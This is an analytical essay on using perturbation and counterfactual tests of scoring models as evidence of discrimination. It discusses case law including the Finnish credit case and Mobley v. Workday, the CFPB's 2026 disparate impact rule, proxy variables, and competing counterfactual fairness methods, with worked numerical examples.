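Much of this reasoning concerns what the system left out. Changing the applicant's sex shows that sex mattered, but not that the lender never looked at his income. The finding of discrimination also didn't settle what explanation the company owed him. Finland's data protection ombudsman separately ordered the company to inform him about the logic of the automated decision and its consequences for him. The same refusal led to both a ruling on discrimination and an order to explain, which supports reading the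 Harvard group's "legally sufficient" as a statement about proof.

Sargeant and Magnusson use the case to translate UK discrimination law, which resembles Finland's, into decision theory. A lender has a model p̂(y | x) that estimates the chance of an outcome y, such as default, from an applicant's data x. It also has a utility function u(a, y), which assigns a value to each action a, such as lending, under each outcome. A protected attribute can change the decision through either the model or the utility function. The model may predict more defaults for men, or the lender may require a lower predicted risk from men than from women. A perturbation test detects this difference in required risk only if the examiner reruns the whole system, including the cut-off, and not just the model.

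They also propose a standard called conditional estimation parity. Among people with the same legitimate features, such as income and debts, the model's error should not depend on the protected attribute. They argue that the Finnish system failed this standard because it still ranked Finnish and Swedish speakers differently after taking other variables into account. But that shows only that the scores differed, and showing that the errors differed would also require each group's actual default rate. That missing evidence matters little to a direct discrimination claim, since by their own account the law prohibits worse treatment on a protected ground even where the groups truly differ in risk.

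### Can a machine intend to discriminate?

A disparate treatment claim under Title VII requires an intentional difference in treatment, but the US Supreme Court does not require malice. Someone who intentionally burns down a neighbour's house commits arson even if the goal is only a better view. Similarly, an employer who treats someone worse partly because of sex discriminates intentionally, whatever the further goal. The employer also need not know who belongs to which group. In the Court's example, an application form has a single box for anyone who is black or Catholic. An employer who rejects everyone who ticks it violates the law, even without learning any applicant's race or religion.

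If a programmer wrote the 15-point deduction into the software on the employer's instructions, intent is easy to prove. In a trained model, nobody chose the deduction. When the developer gave the model race as an input, a claimant can argue that the employer adopted a rule that makes hiring depend on race, like the box on the form. The argument is weaker when a language model infers an applicant's sex from her first name and marks her down, though nobody asked for this or noticed it. Sargeant and Magnusson report that the prevailing view in US scholarship is that disparate treatment will be hard to prove for algorithms.

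An employer that sees the model's decisions flip and keeps using it can no longer plead ignorance, but it is less clear whether that knowledge amounts to intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans, the Supreme Court held that foreseeing harm to women was not enough to show intent, and that the state must have chosen the policy because of that harm. But the preference in *Feeney* applied to veterans of either sex, whereas a model that reverses its decision when only the sex changes treats men and women differently. A claimant therefore has a good argument that *Feeney* does not protect the employer. If she still cannot prove intent, she may have a disparate impact claim, which does not require it.

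UK law avoids most of this difficulty because its courts do not require a "hostile or malicious motive", a phrase quoted by Sargeant and Magnusson. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council gave free swimming to people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James and his wife were both 61, so he had to pay and she did not. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords found direct discrimination because Mr James would have swum free if he had been a woman.

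UK judges still ask why a person received worse treatment. In the *JFS* case (2009), about a Jewish school's admissions, Lady Hale distinguished cases where everyone knows which criterion the decision-maker applied from cases where the court must examine the decision-maker's mental processes, conscious or not. A model has no mental processes for a court to examine in the ordinary way. Claimants will therefore want courts to treat a learned dependence on sex as a criterion. If changing only the person's sex in the input changes the outcome, that is good evidence that the system applies such a criterion.

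The test also suits the way European courts compare a complainant with a "comparator", a person who is alike except for the protected attribute. The comparator may be hypothetical. The Finnish act, for example, covers someone who is treated worse than another person "would be treated" in a comparable situation. In *KKO:2018:39* (2018), the Supreme Court of Finland compared an employer's treatment of an obese applicant it had turned down with how other people would have fared in a comparable situation. A judge usually has to guess how an employer would have treated a hypothetical comparator, but an examiner with a stored model can run the comparator's application through it.

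Italian law allows hypothetical comparisons too, as *Counterfactual fairness* notes in its study of a court case over a food delivery company's ranking of its riders. If a rider had an accident at work, the company ran a simulation so that the ranking would not penalise the absence. The court concluded that the ranking ignored certain other reasons for absence because the company chose this deliberately, not because of a technical limitation. A company that already runs such simulations for some reasons for absence will find it hard to argue that it could not have tested others.

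### The defendant's answers

A defendant can admit that changing the protected attribute changes the outcome, and argue that the law permits it. US credit law allows lenders to favour applicants aged 62 or over, and to consider age when judging whether an applicant's income will soon fall because of retirement, according to TexasLawHelp, a legal information site. If an examiner changes a 50-year-old applicant's age to 65 and her refusal becomes an approval, the difference may therefore be lawful. In the UK, financial firms are allowed to use age to price risk.

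A US court has also accepted a model that uses sex. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), which Sargeant and Magnusson discuss, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a score that predicts reoffending and takes gender into account, because including gender made the score more accurate. Accuracy did not make the pension scheme in *Manhart* lawful, but that case was decided under Title VII, whereas Loomis claimed a violation of due process and did not bring an equal protection claim. A decision that changes when only sex is changed can therefore be unlawful in hiring but acceptable in sentencing.

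EU law leaves less room for justification. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, point out that a legitimate aim generally cannot justify direct discrimination. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, notes an exception for genuine occupational requirements but says it is hard to meet. She also discusses employers who adopt a model because their managers are biased. If the model is less biased than the managers, that may help to justify indirect discrimination, but it is not a defence when the model rejects an applicant because of her sex.

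A company might also argue that somebody else made the decision. AlgorithmWatch reports that Svea Ekonomi got its score from an outside provider, although Sargeant and Magnusson describe the scoring system as the company's own. Either way, the tribunal held Svea Ekonomi, which refused the credit, responsible. In the US, *Mobley v. Workday* raises the separate question of whether the software's supplier is also liable.

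A person may also make the decision after seeing the system's output. If a recruiter reads each recommendation and then decides for herself, a change in the recommendation does not show that her decision would have changed. The claimant also needs evidence that she usually followed the recommendations. Under *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a US employer can be liable when a prejudiced supervisor's report leads a neutral manager to fire someone. But the supervisor must have intended that result, so the rule is hard to apply to software.

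The effect of a flip on the burden of proof also differs. In *Comcast* the burden stayed with the claimant throughout. In the Finnish obesity case, the applicant first presented enough evidence for the court to presume discrimination, and then the employer had to prove that it had rejected her solely for objective, non-discriminatory reasons. EU directives provide for the same shift. An employer facing a flip would then have to explain it, which may require the examination of the system's internal workings that black-box testing was supposed to avoid.

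### The test as evidence

In a US federal court, an expert witness would normally present the result of a rerun. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the party calling the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges are to consider, among other things, whether others can test the method, whether it has a known error rate and whether experts in the field generally accept it.

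A rerun of a deterministic model should do well by these standards, because the other side's expert can repeat it and should get the same two scores. An expert testing a language model needs to run it repeatedly under both values of the attribute to give an error rate. The defendant will probably focus on whether the test fits the case, for instance by arguing that the claimant's expert used a newer version of the model, changed some other detail along with race, or tested invented applicants instead of the claimant.

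Courts have long accepted a similar experiment on people. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a company told a black tester that it had no apartments available and told a white tester that it did. The Supreme Court allowed the black tester to sue, although she never meant to rent, because the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about available housing. The white tester could not sue on that basis because he had been told the truth. Few other statutes create such a right, so a researcher who sends invented applications to a lender's model may find discrimination without being able to sue over it. An applicant whom the lender actually refused can sue and use the rerun as evidence.

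A German ruling comes even closer to the perturbation test. A woman used an online form to ask an estate agent for flat viewings, sometimes under non-German names and sometimes under German ones such as Schmidt, with the same stated income, employment and household size. The agent repeatedly turned down the enquiries under non-German names and offered viewings in response to the others. In January 2026 the Federal Court of Justice held that this was sufficient indication of ethnic discrimination, according to BUG's *Discrimination based on ethnic origin by a real estate agent*. Kirschner (2026) reports that the agent must pay €3,000 and that the court considers test enquiries a permissible way to prove discrimination. The woman did not have to show what the agent was thinking. Because the decision-maker was human, the court did not have to consider model versions or random outputs.

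Claimants from majority groups can use the test on the same terms as other claimants. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman claimed that her employer had passed her over for promotion and demoted her because of her sexual orientation. Because she belonged to a majority group, lower courts had required extra evidence that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. The Finnish applicant was also a man and a native speaker of the majority language, and Equinet records the country's ombudsman as saying that his case shows anybody can suffer discrimination. An employer that adds 15 points to group B's scores to offset a bias in its model should therefore expect applicants from group A to use the same test. Those who just missed the pass mark would pass if the examiner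 changed their group, and since *Ames* they need no more evidence than anyone else.

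## If the outcome does not change, is the system cleared?

An unchanged outcome is much weaker evidence than a changed one. If a refusal stands after the examiner changes the applicant's race, the race field made no difference to that decision, but this does not show that the system treats the races equally. Race may have lowered the applicant's score without affecting the decision, mattered only in combination with another attribute, or had an effect too small to distinguish from a language model's random variation. Running the test more times and on a wider range of applications can address these problems, but not the system's use of other inputs as proxies for race.

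The best result a system can achieve is that no score changes when the examiner tries every possible application with every value of the attribute. Then f(x, a) = f(x, a′) for every x, so the system behaves exactly like one that never receives the attribute. A developer can therefore guarantee a pass by deleting the field, whatever the model does with the rest of the application.

### A postcode that costs 15 points

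Suppose the lender's model has no field for group membership, but deducts 15 points from everyone in a certain postcode. 80% of group B's applicants live in that postcode, compared with 10% of group A's. The average penalty is therefore 12 points for group B and 1.5 for group A. Yet no score changes when the examiner changes the recorded group.

The deduction still changes who gets a loan. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 400 score at least 615 before the deduction and another 50 score from 600 to 614. Suppose also that, within each group, the share of applicants living in the postcode is the same in both score bands as in the whole group. The lender approves anyone with at least 600 points, so the deduction makes no difference to the 400. Because of the deduction, the lender refuses 40 of the other 50 in group B and five of the 50 in group A. It therefore approves 410 people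 from group B and 445 from group A, even though the flip rate is zero.

The examiner could change the postcode instead. That would turn all 45 refusals into approvals, but it would show only that the postcode matters. A group A resident of the postcode loses the same 15 points as her group B neighbour, so a court that changes one thing at a time, as in *Bostock*, would not find that race caused either refusal. (Some methods also move the applicant to a postcode typical of the other group, which raises difficulties of its own.)

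How well the postcode identifies a person's group depends on each group's share of applicants. If the two groups are equally large, 89% of applicants from the postcode belong to group B. If group B makes up only a tenth of all applicants, the figure is 47%. The average penalties are 12 and 1.5 points in both cases. An input can therefore be a poor guide to any one person's race and still produce a large gap between the groups' average penalties.

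### Why removing the attribute is not enough

Doshi-Velez and colleagues warned in 2017 that AI systems can easily reconstruct traits such as race from large amounts of other data. Shopping patterns and records of health care use, for example, can each reveal a person's age, gender and social class. The common assumption that a decision-maker who never learned an applicant's race could not have used it may therefore not hold for AI systems.

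This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the lender trains a new model on its old scores, leaving out the group field but keeping the postcode. The old scores were 15 points lower for group B than for otherwise identical applicants from group A, and the groups are equally large. In the postcode, where 89% of applicants belong to group B, the old deduction averaged 13.3 points. Elsewhere, where 18% do, it averaged 2.7. A model that fits these averages will score residents of the postcode 10.6 points lower. The resulting gap between the groups is 7.4 points, about half the original 15, and other inputs that differ between the groups could bring it closer to 15.

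Doshi-Velez and colleagues want companies to collect protected attributes because nobody can find the proxies for age in a dataset that doesn't include age. If a dispute arises over an unrecorded attribute, they suggest that the developer might quickly train a model to estimate it, or that the two sides might agree on a substitute.

The problem has already come up in a lawsuit that accuses Workday, whose software many employers use to screen job applicants, of discriminating by age, among other things. Workday argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained from Workday did not include it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Lenders have a similar problem because US rules bar them from asking about race on most consumer loans other than mortgages, so some estimate applicants' race statistically to check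 for disparities.

Free text makes removal even harder. Deleting the name from a résumé leaves the schools, employers, dates and gaps. Derek Mobley, who brought the Workday case, lists Morehouse College, a historically black college for men. The plaintiffs argue that this could have indicated his race, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). If an examiner changed only his name, both versions of the résumé would list Morehouse. HR Dive (2026) reports that another plaintiff, who survived cancer and has asthma, alleges that the software uses data such as employment interruptions and medical leave, which often go with health conditions. No court has found that the software made these inferences.

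A developer can check how much information about an applicant's group remains by removing the names and training a second model to guess the group from the rest of the text. If the second model beats chance on résumés it has not seen, the information is still there, although the hiring model may not use it.

Workday told HR Dive that its tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". That could be true even of a model that relies heavily on proxies for those characteristics. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which Workday disputes. A model trained that way could favour what most current staff have in common, such as certain colleges or an unbroken work history, without estimating anyone's race or health.

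### A clean score and a human decision

A model that uses neither race nor a proxy for it may still be only one stage of the decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that a company could verify that its AI system does not discriminate, but an employee could then combine the system's recommendation with the forbidden information and make a biased final choice. Suppose the model gives an applicant 605 points, and a loan officer who has met her refuses the loan anyway. Rerunning the model with her race changed gives 605 again, which is accurate but irrelevant to why she was refused. To check for bias at this stage, the lender would have to compare how often its officers overrule approvals for each group.

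A pass also covers only the configuration the examiner tested. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to Workday's court filings, each customer decides which of the disputed features to switch on and how to configure them. If so, a pass at one employer would not clear the software at another.

### What group statistics add

Disparate impact law was designed for rules like the postcode deduction. Until July 2026, under the official commentary on US credit rules, a lender could justify such a rule by showing that it met a legitimate business need. The defence failed if a less harmful practice would have met that need about as well.

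The disproportionate effect is visible only when many applicants are compared. The postcode deduction takes the same 15 points from each of the 45 people refused because of it, and the complaint is that 40 of them belong to group B. The approval rates are 41% for group B and 44.5% for the other group. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine, so a court might reasonably want more evidence. With 10,000 in each group, chance would almost never produce such a gap.

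The gap does not prove that the deduction is illegal, because the postcode may predict missed payments, for example if a large local employer has closed. Rerunning the system becomes useful again if the examiner changes the suspect rule instead of the applicant's race. Without the deduction, the lender would approve 450 people from each group, 45 more loans in all. If the lender's data suggest that these 45 borrowers would repay about as reliably as the others, or that payment history predicts defaults as well as the postcode does, the lender has a less harmful practice available.

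### *Mobley v. Workday*

The Workday case has raised this legal issue without a perturbation test. Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in a California federal court in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claim proceed, according to *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*. Passing a perturbation test might have helped Workday against the intentional discrimination claim, but it would not answer the disparate impact claim.

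Workday also argued that it was not the employer. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that the court accepted Workday could plausibly be its customers' agent, because they had handed it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates. In June 2026 the judge went further, ruling that under California law Workday can be directly liable for its own part in the screening, whether or not its customers are liable, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

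The plaintiff with asthma lost her disability claim in March 2026 because the complaint gave no facts about how the software disadvantaged people with physical disabilities. She then added the allegations about medical leave and similar proxies. In June the judge let the claim go ahead, but decided only that her earlier order permitted the new allegations, not that they were true.

The age claims depend on a disputed reading of the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts have held that the law lets employees, but not job applicants, claim disparate impact. Judge Lin disagreed in March 2026, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The table shows where each theory stood in November 2026.

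| Theory | Status |
|---|---|
| Workday intended to discriminate | Dismissed |
| Disparate impact on black applicants | Going ahead |
| Disparate impact on Asian American applicants | Dismissed, because the plaintiff added it without permission |
| Disparate impact on applicants over 40 | Going ahead, with more than 15,000 people signed up |
| Disparate impact on disabled applicants, including through proxies | Going ahead |
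| Race, sex and age claims under California law | Going ahead |
| Workday is liable as its customers' agent | Going ahead |
| Workday is liable as an employer that uses the tools on its own applicants | Struck out, because the plaintiffs added it without permission |

These rulings decide which claims the plaintiffs may pursue, not whether the software discriminates. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the judge to let them sue on behalf of nationwide classes, alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. In November Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which she had provisionally approved in May 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says that applicants described the same outcome, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that used a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that did not. That comparison proves little by itself, because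 most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. Comparing the gap in outcomes between groups of applicants at the two sets of employers would be more informative. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Early in the case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, backed Mobley against Workday's motion to dismiss and cited its own guidance on algorithms, which it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order directs the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop relying on the theory. The Federal Trade Commission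 had also given up the theory by August 2026, according to Berry (2026), *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

An executive order can direct which cases agencies bring, but it cannot repeal a statute or stop a private lawsuit. The Supreme Court has held that Title VII and the Fair Housing Act allow disparate impact claims, and it held the same for the age discrimination law in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005). Mobley could therefore continue without the government's help.

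Disparate-impact claims were more vulnerable in credit law, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) allows them. Their main authority was Regulation B, the rules that implement the act, which had stated since 1977 that Congress intended an "effects test". CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April and in force since 21 July, replaces that statement with its opposite.

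The rule keeps liability for disparate treatment. Under the new commentary, neutral criteria are illegal only if they function as proxies for protected characteristics and somebody "designed or applied" them intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on those characteristics. The deduction is therefore still illegal if the lender chose the postcode because group B lives there. But if a model learned the deduction from past defaults and nobody meant to disadvantage group B, it is legal under the bureau's reading, however large the gap in approvals.

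The hard case is a lender that discovers the gap and keeps the deduction. In *Feeney*, foreseeing harm to women did not prove intent. That favours this lender, because the postcode deduction applies to residents of every race, much as the preference in *Feeney* applied to veterans of both sexes. The rule does not specify what evidence would prove intent. When one commenter asked the CFPB to declare that statistical imbalances alone are not enough, the agency replied that courts are better placed to decide.

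### The bureau's reasons and its critics'

The CFPB relies mainly on the wording of ECOA, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. Title VII and the age discrimination law also forbid employers to "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Supreme Court treated such phrases as referring to the consequences of an action, and ECOA contains no similar phrase.

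The bureau also argues that the threat of liability could push lenders to consider race when they set policies, which ECOA is meant to prevent and which may violate the Constitution. It adds that lenders might avoid new methods, including AI models that could help them lend to more people, because they cannot be sure how those methods will affect each group.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal came from individuals, and most commenters opposed it. Critics pointed out that one section of the Fair Housing Act, like ECOA, has no wording about effects, yet the Supreme Court read it to cover disparate impact. The bureau answered that this section exempts property appraisers, which would be pointless if the law covered only disparate treatment, and that ECOA has no comparable exemption.

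Critics also cited a Senate report from 1976, the year Congress added race to the act. The report says that courts and agencies may look at the effects of a lender's practices and use *Griggs* as a guide. The bureau does not deny that the report supports the critics, but gives it less weight than the statute's words. Critics also objected that, in practice, intent is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision. The bureau acknowledges this objection but replies that the limits of the law are Congress's choice.

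The textual argument is respectable, and a Supreme Court that gives little weight to committee reports may well accept it. But the section of the Fair Housing Act shows that the missing words are not always decisive. Courts also need not defer to the bureau's reading. Two federal appeals courts have found that ECOA allows disparate impact claims, though the Supreme Court vacated one decision on other grounds. Two other appeals courts have assumed that ECOA allows these claims without deciding the question.

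On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to overturn the rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such lawsuit. In the meantime, ECOA protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down.

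### Is a passed test now a defence?

Under federal credit law as the bureau reads it, passing the test is closer to a full defence than it was before. Lenders no longer have to justify unintended gaps between groups, and the remaining claims are for disparate treatment, which the test was designed to detect. This matters most when the model receives the protected attribute and could have used it. If the model never receives the attribute, as is normal for race in consumer lending, it is certain to pass, and the result adds nothing to the lender's statement that it does not collect the data.

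The exception for intentional proxies also limits the defence. Black-box tests give identical results whether the lender aimed a deduction at group B or a model learned it by itself. To tell the two apart, a claimant needs to know who chose the inputs, what alternatives they considered and what they knew about the people affected. Group statistics may help raise the suspicion, but the proof is likely to be in emails, design documents and training records. The 2017 argument that nobody needs to look inside the system is therefore weakest for intentional proxies, which the new rule still forbids.

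The defence also depends on the type of loan and the state. Suppose a lender uses the same postcode deduction for car loans and mortgages. Under the CFPB's reading, an applicant refused a car loan has no federal credit claim unless she can prove intent, but an applicant refused a mortgage can still claim disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. Passing the test does not defeat that claim. The CFPB acknowledges that other federal and state laws still impose disparate-impact liability, and one anonymous commenter predicted that banks would hardly change their compliance programmes as a result.

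Some states are moving in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. New Jersey has adopted a new disparate impact rule, and in September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike it down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association argues that lenders can comply only by making race-conscious choices that federal law forbids.

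## Is it possible to change only a person's race or sex?

An examiner who runs a perturbation test assumes that an applicant's race or sex can be changed while everything else stays the same. On a form with a separate box for sex, the examiner only has to change that box. But some scholars argue that the same applicant with a different sex could not exist, so the edited form can't describe that person. If they are right, the examiner has still measured whether changing the box changes the decision, but that may not be the effect of sex.

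### The objection

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, takes her title from a 1984 television sketch. Murphy, a black comedian made up as a white man, gets a free newspaper and a $50,000 bank loan without showing any identification. Kohler-Hausmann uses the sketch to illustrate the logic of experiments that send out matched applicants who differ only in race. She accepts that these experiments can provide evidence of discrimination, but rejects the usual explanation, that they isolate the effect of race on otherwise identical people.

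Her argument starts from the view that racial categories come from history, such as slavery, segregation and immigration law, not biology. On this view race, unlike freckles, affects where a person grows up, which schools she attends and how others interpret what she does. A black woman of 40 can't become white on the day she applies for a loan and keep the same past, because much of that past would have been different if she had been white from birth.

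Giving two applicants the same credentials does not ensure that they differ only in race. Suppose a researcher puts the same high school diploma on a black applicant's CV and a white applicant's. Segregation and neglect left many black neighbourhoods with worse schools, so an employer may assume that the diploma is worth less on the black applicant's CV. If the researcher names a well-known, mostly white school on both, the employer may make other assumptions about how the black applicant got in. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that no choice of credentials is neutral. The researcher has to decide which similarities matter, which takes knowledge of the society and a view about what is fair.

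In her example about sex, a man and a woman with identical CVs apply for jobs wearing identical skirts, and the man gets fewer offers. The skirt means something different to the employer when a man wears it. She argues that whether the man has suffered discrimination depends on what employers may fairly expect men and women to wear, which the experiment can't settle.

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) extends the objection to the causal diagrams that computer scientists use to define fairness. A standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. The gap disappeared within departments; it arose because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. In the usual diagram, one arrow runs from sex directly to admission, and another runs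 from sex through choice of department to admission. The method assumes modularity, which means that a researcher can switch off one arrow and leave everything else unchanged, including what sex is.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that some of these "effects" are part of what sex is as a social category. Belief in the Pope's authority, for example, is part of what Catholicism is, so being Catholic does not cause that belief the way a thrown rock causes a window to break. Similarly, they argue, associating mathematics with men is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in this society. If that association disappeared, sex would mean something different, and nobody could assume that its other effects would stay the same.

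They also argue that a bare physical trait could not explain why discrimination is wrong. A university that rejected people with attached earlobes would be irrational, perhaps cruel, but it would not be committing the kind of wrong that discrimination law exists to prevent. This is a good point about moral theory, but it matters less in court. The legislature has already chosen to protect sex and not earlobes, so a judge who sees that changing a person's sex changes the decision need not work out why sex deserves protection. The objection matters more when the parties disagree about what counts as part of the attribute, as the judges did in *Bostock*.

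### Changing what the decision-maker sees

In 2011 the legal scholar James Greiner and the statistician Donald Rubin proposed a way round the problem, an approach that Kohler-Hausmann describes and criticises. They ask what the decision-maker would do if he perceived the applicant as white, rather than what would happen if she were white. This avoids having to imagine a different life for the applicant, because everything that happened before the decision-maker learned her race is treated as fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view among researchers who study causal inference, and say that these researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment.

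The approach assumes that the signal of race means the same thing to every decision-maker, that it does not matter how the decision-maker came to perceive it, and that one decision-maker's response does not depend on what the others see. These assumptions are doubtful for people, but a stored model that reads a recorded field comes much closer to meeting them. The code "F" is the same in every application, the model reads it the same way each time, and one test does not affect the next.

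The diploma problem also becomes easier. Suppose a model has learned to give applicants in group A 20 points for a diploma and those in group B only five. Changing the group on an application with a diploma then changes the score by 15 points. Kohler-Hausmann treats the diploma's different meaning as a reason to deny that the two candidates are identical, whereas an examiner uses the test partly to detect that difference.

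The reply works less well when someone's judgment of the applicant is an input. Suppose a recruiter meets each applicant and rates the applicant's confidence out of ten, and the model uses the rating. If the recruiter marks black applicants down, an examiner who changes the race field but keeps the rating will treat the recruiter's bias as a fact about the applicant, and the test may find no discrimination.

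A similar dispute arose in *United States v. Johnson* (2015), in which the Justice Department accused a North Carolina sheriff of discriminating against Latino drivers. One of its experts used 20,059 traffic stop forms to compare what happened to Latino and other drivers after officers stopped them. The judge was not persuaded, partly because the expert had not allowed for factors such as drivers' behaviour towards the officers. But an officer's treatment of a driver can affect both how the driver behaves and what the officer writes down. Under Greiner and Rubin's approach, anything the officer recorded after perceiving the driver's ethnicity is therefore unsafe to hold fixed. An examiner of an automated system should likewise check whether someone who knew the applicant's race or sex produced any of the inputs.

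Even when every input is clean in this sense, the approach is narrow. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge, in a passage Kohler-Hausmann quotes, that much depends on a willingness to "exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". If a woman has less experience because she took time out to raise children, the approach takes her shorter record as given. It also has no single field to change when a model reads free text, where a name may signal both race and other things.

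### Changing the traits that sex affects

A rival design, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017 as counterfactual fairness, changes those other traits too. It tests what the system would have decided if the applicant had belonged to another group and experienced the consequences of belonging to it. This requires a causal model, a set of equations for how the attribute affects everything else the system uses.

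Suppose an employer's software scores applicants only on E, their years of recorded experience. The score is 480 + 12E, and the pass mark is 600, so an applicant needs ten years. Suppose also that being a woman in this occupation costs three years of experience, mainly because of time spent caring for children. The causal model is

E = 12 − 3A + U

where A is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and U stands for everything else that makes a person's experience differ from the average for their sex. A woman with eight years scores 576 and fails. Working out her counterfactual takes three steps:

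1. **Abduction** uses her record to find her own value of U. Since 8 = 12 − 3 + U, her U is −1, which means she has a year less than the average woman.
2. **Action** sets A to 0 and leaves U alone.
3. **Prediction** runs the equation again. Her experience becomes 12 − 0 − 1 = 11 years, which scores 612 and passes.

The decision changes, so the system is not counterfactually fair to her. A perturbation test would change her recorded sex, keep the eight years, and get 576 again. (In more complicated models the record doesn't pin down U exactly. Abduction then gives a range of values with probabilities, and the definition compares the chances of each decision.)

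Now suppose the employer tries to correct the problem by adding 36 points to every woman's score, the equivalent of three years' experience. The woman with eight years scores 612 and passes. Her male counterpart with 11 years also scores 612, so the system is now counterfactually fair. But a perturbation test compares her with a man who has eight years, scores 576 and fails, so the correction has created a flip under that test. A rejected man with seven, eight or nine years' experience could use that flip to claim disparate treatment.

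Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection also applies to this design, arguably with more force. In the equation, the only effect of being a woman is to subtract three years of experience. If caring for children is part of what being a woman means in that society, removing its effect on experience while leaving the rest of the model unchanged is the kind of operation they say makes no sense. The perturbation test at least doesn't require an estimate of how much experience a person loses by being a woman.

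### How many cases each design finds

*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) combines counterfactual fairness with comparisons between real people. For each woman in a dataset, the method finds the k women most like her. It then uses a causal model to construct her male counterpart and finds the k men most like him. The method flags possible discrimination when the system refuses a larger share of these women than of these men. An older method, situation testing, differs only in looking for men who resemble the woman herself.

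In their opening example, a woman with a salary of $35,000 asks for a loan. Her male counterpart has a salary of $50,796 and $13,852 in his account. The bank in their simulation approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeds $225,000. His total is only $120,056, so the bank would refuse him too, which shows that adjusting a woman's record upwards does not guarantee that she has a case.

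Alvarez and Ruggieri tested the methods on 5,000 simulated loan applications and on records of 21,790 real applicants to US law schools. They generated the law school admission decisions themselves, using a rule that gave grades a weight of 60% and the entrance exam 40%, with a cut-off based on typical entrants to Yale. The table shows how many people each method flagged when k was 15.

| People tested | Situation testing | Counterfactual fairness | Counterfactual situation testing |
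|---|---|---|---|
| 1,712 women seeking loans | 55 | 376 | 288 |
| About 3,500 non-white law applicants | 33 | 231 | 256 |
| About 9,500 female law applicants | 77 | 56 | 78 |
| About 1,800 non-white female law applicants | 14 | 113 | 130 |

A perturbation test would find no cases in any row, because neither decision rule uses sex or race. The 55 loan cases that situation testing found therefore result from imperfect matching. Under the bank's rule, applicants with the same salary and balance get the same decision, but in these cases the matched men earned about $1,800 more on average than the matched women.

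The higher counts in the other two columns come from the causal model. In the loan simulation, that model is correct because Alvarez and Ruggieri used it to generate the data, but nobody knows the correct model for the law school applicants. For race, adjusting the comparison raised the count from 33 to 256. For sex, it made almost no difference, and the adjusted method found fewer statistically significant cases, 43 compared with 57 without the adjustment. Their model presumably gives sex a much smaller effect than race on grades and exam scores.

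The last row concerns applicants who belong to two protected groups. When Alvarez and Ruggieri tested race and sex separately and counted only women flagged by both tests, their method found eight cases instead of 130. This supports treating non-white women as a separate group, although the size of the gap again depends on the causal model.

Flagging more people does not by itself make a method better, because no independent record shows which of them suffered discrimination. Some of the flagged cases look weak. When the comparison groups also included each woman and her counterpart, the new method flagged 420 women seeking loans, 44 more than counterfactual fairness did. The paper's figures imply that the bank had approved all 44. The method flagged them because the bank refused some women like them. Alvarez and Ruggieri reasonably argue that courts want evidence of a pattern and not just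 one comparison, but these 44 women have no refusal to challenge.

The paper's formula for margins of error can also be misleading for small samples. In one loan case, the bank refused all 16 women in the comparison and none of the 16 men, and the formula gave a margin of error of zero, which so few people can't justify. The paper mentions more exact methods for small samples, and an expert witness would be wise to use one.

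### Which comparator does the law use?

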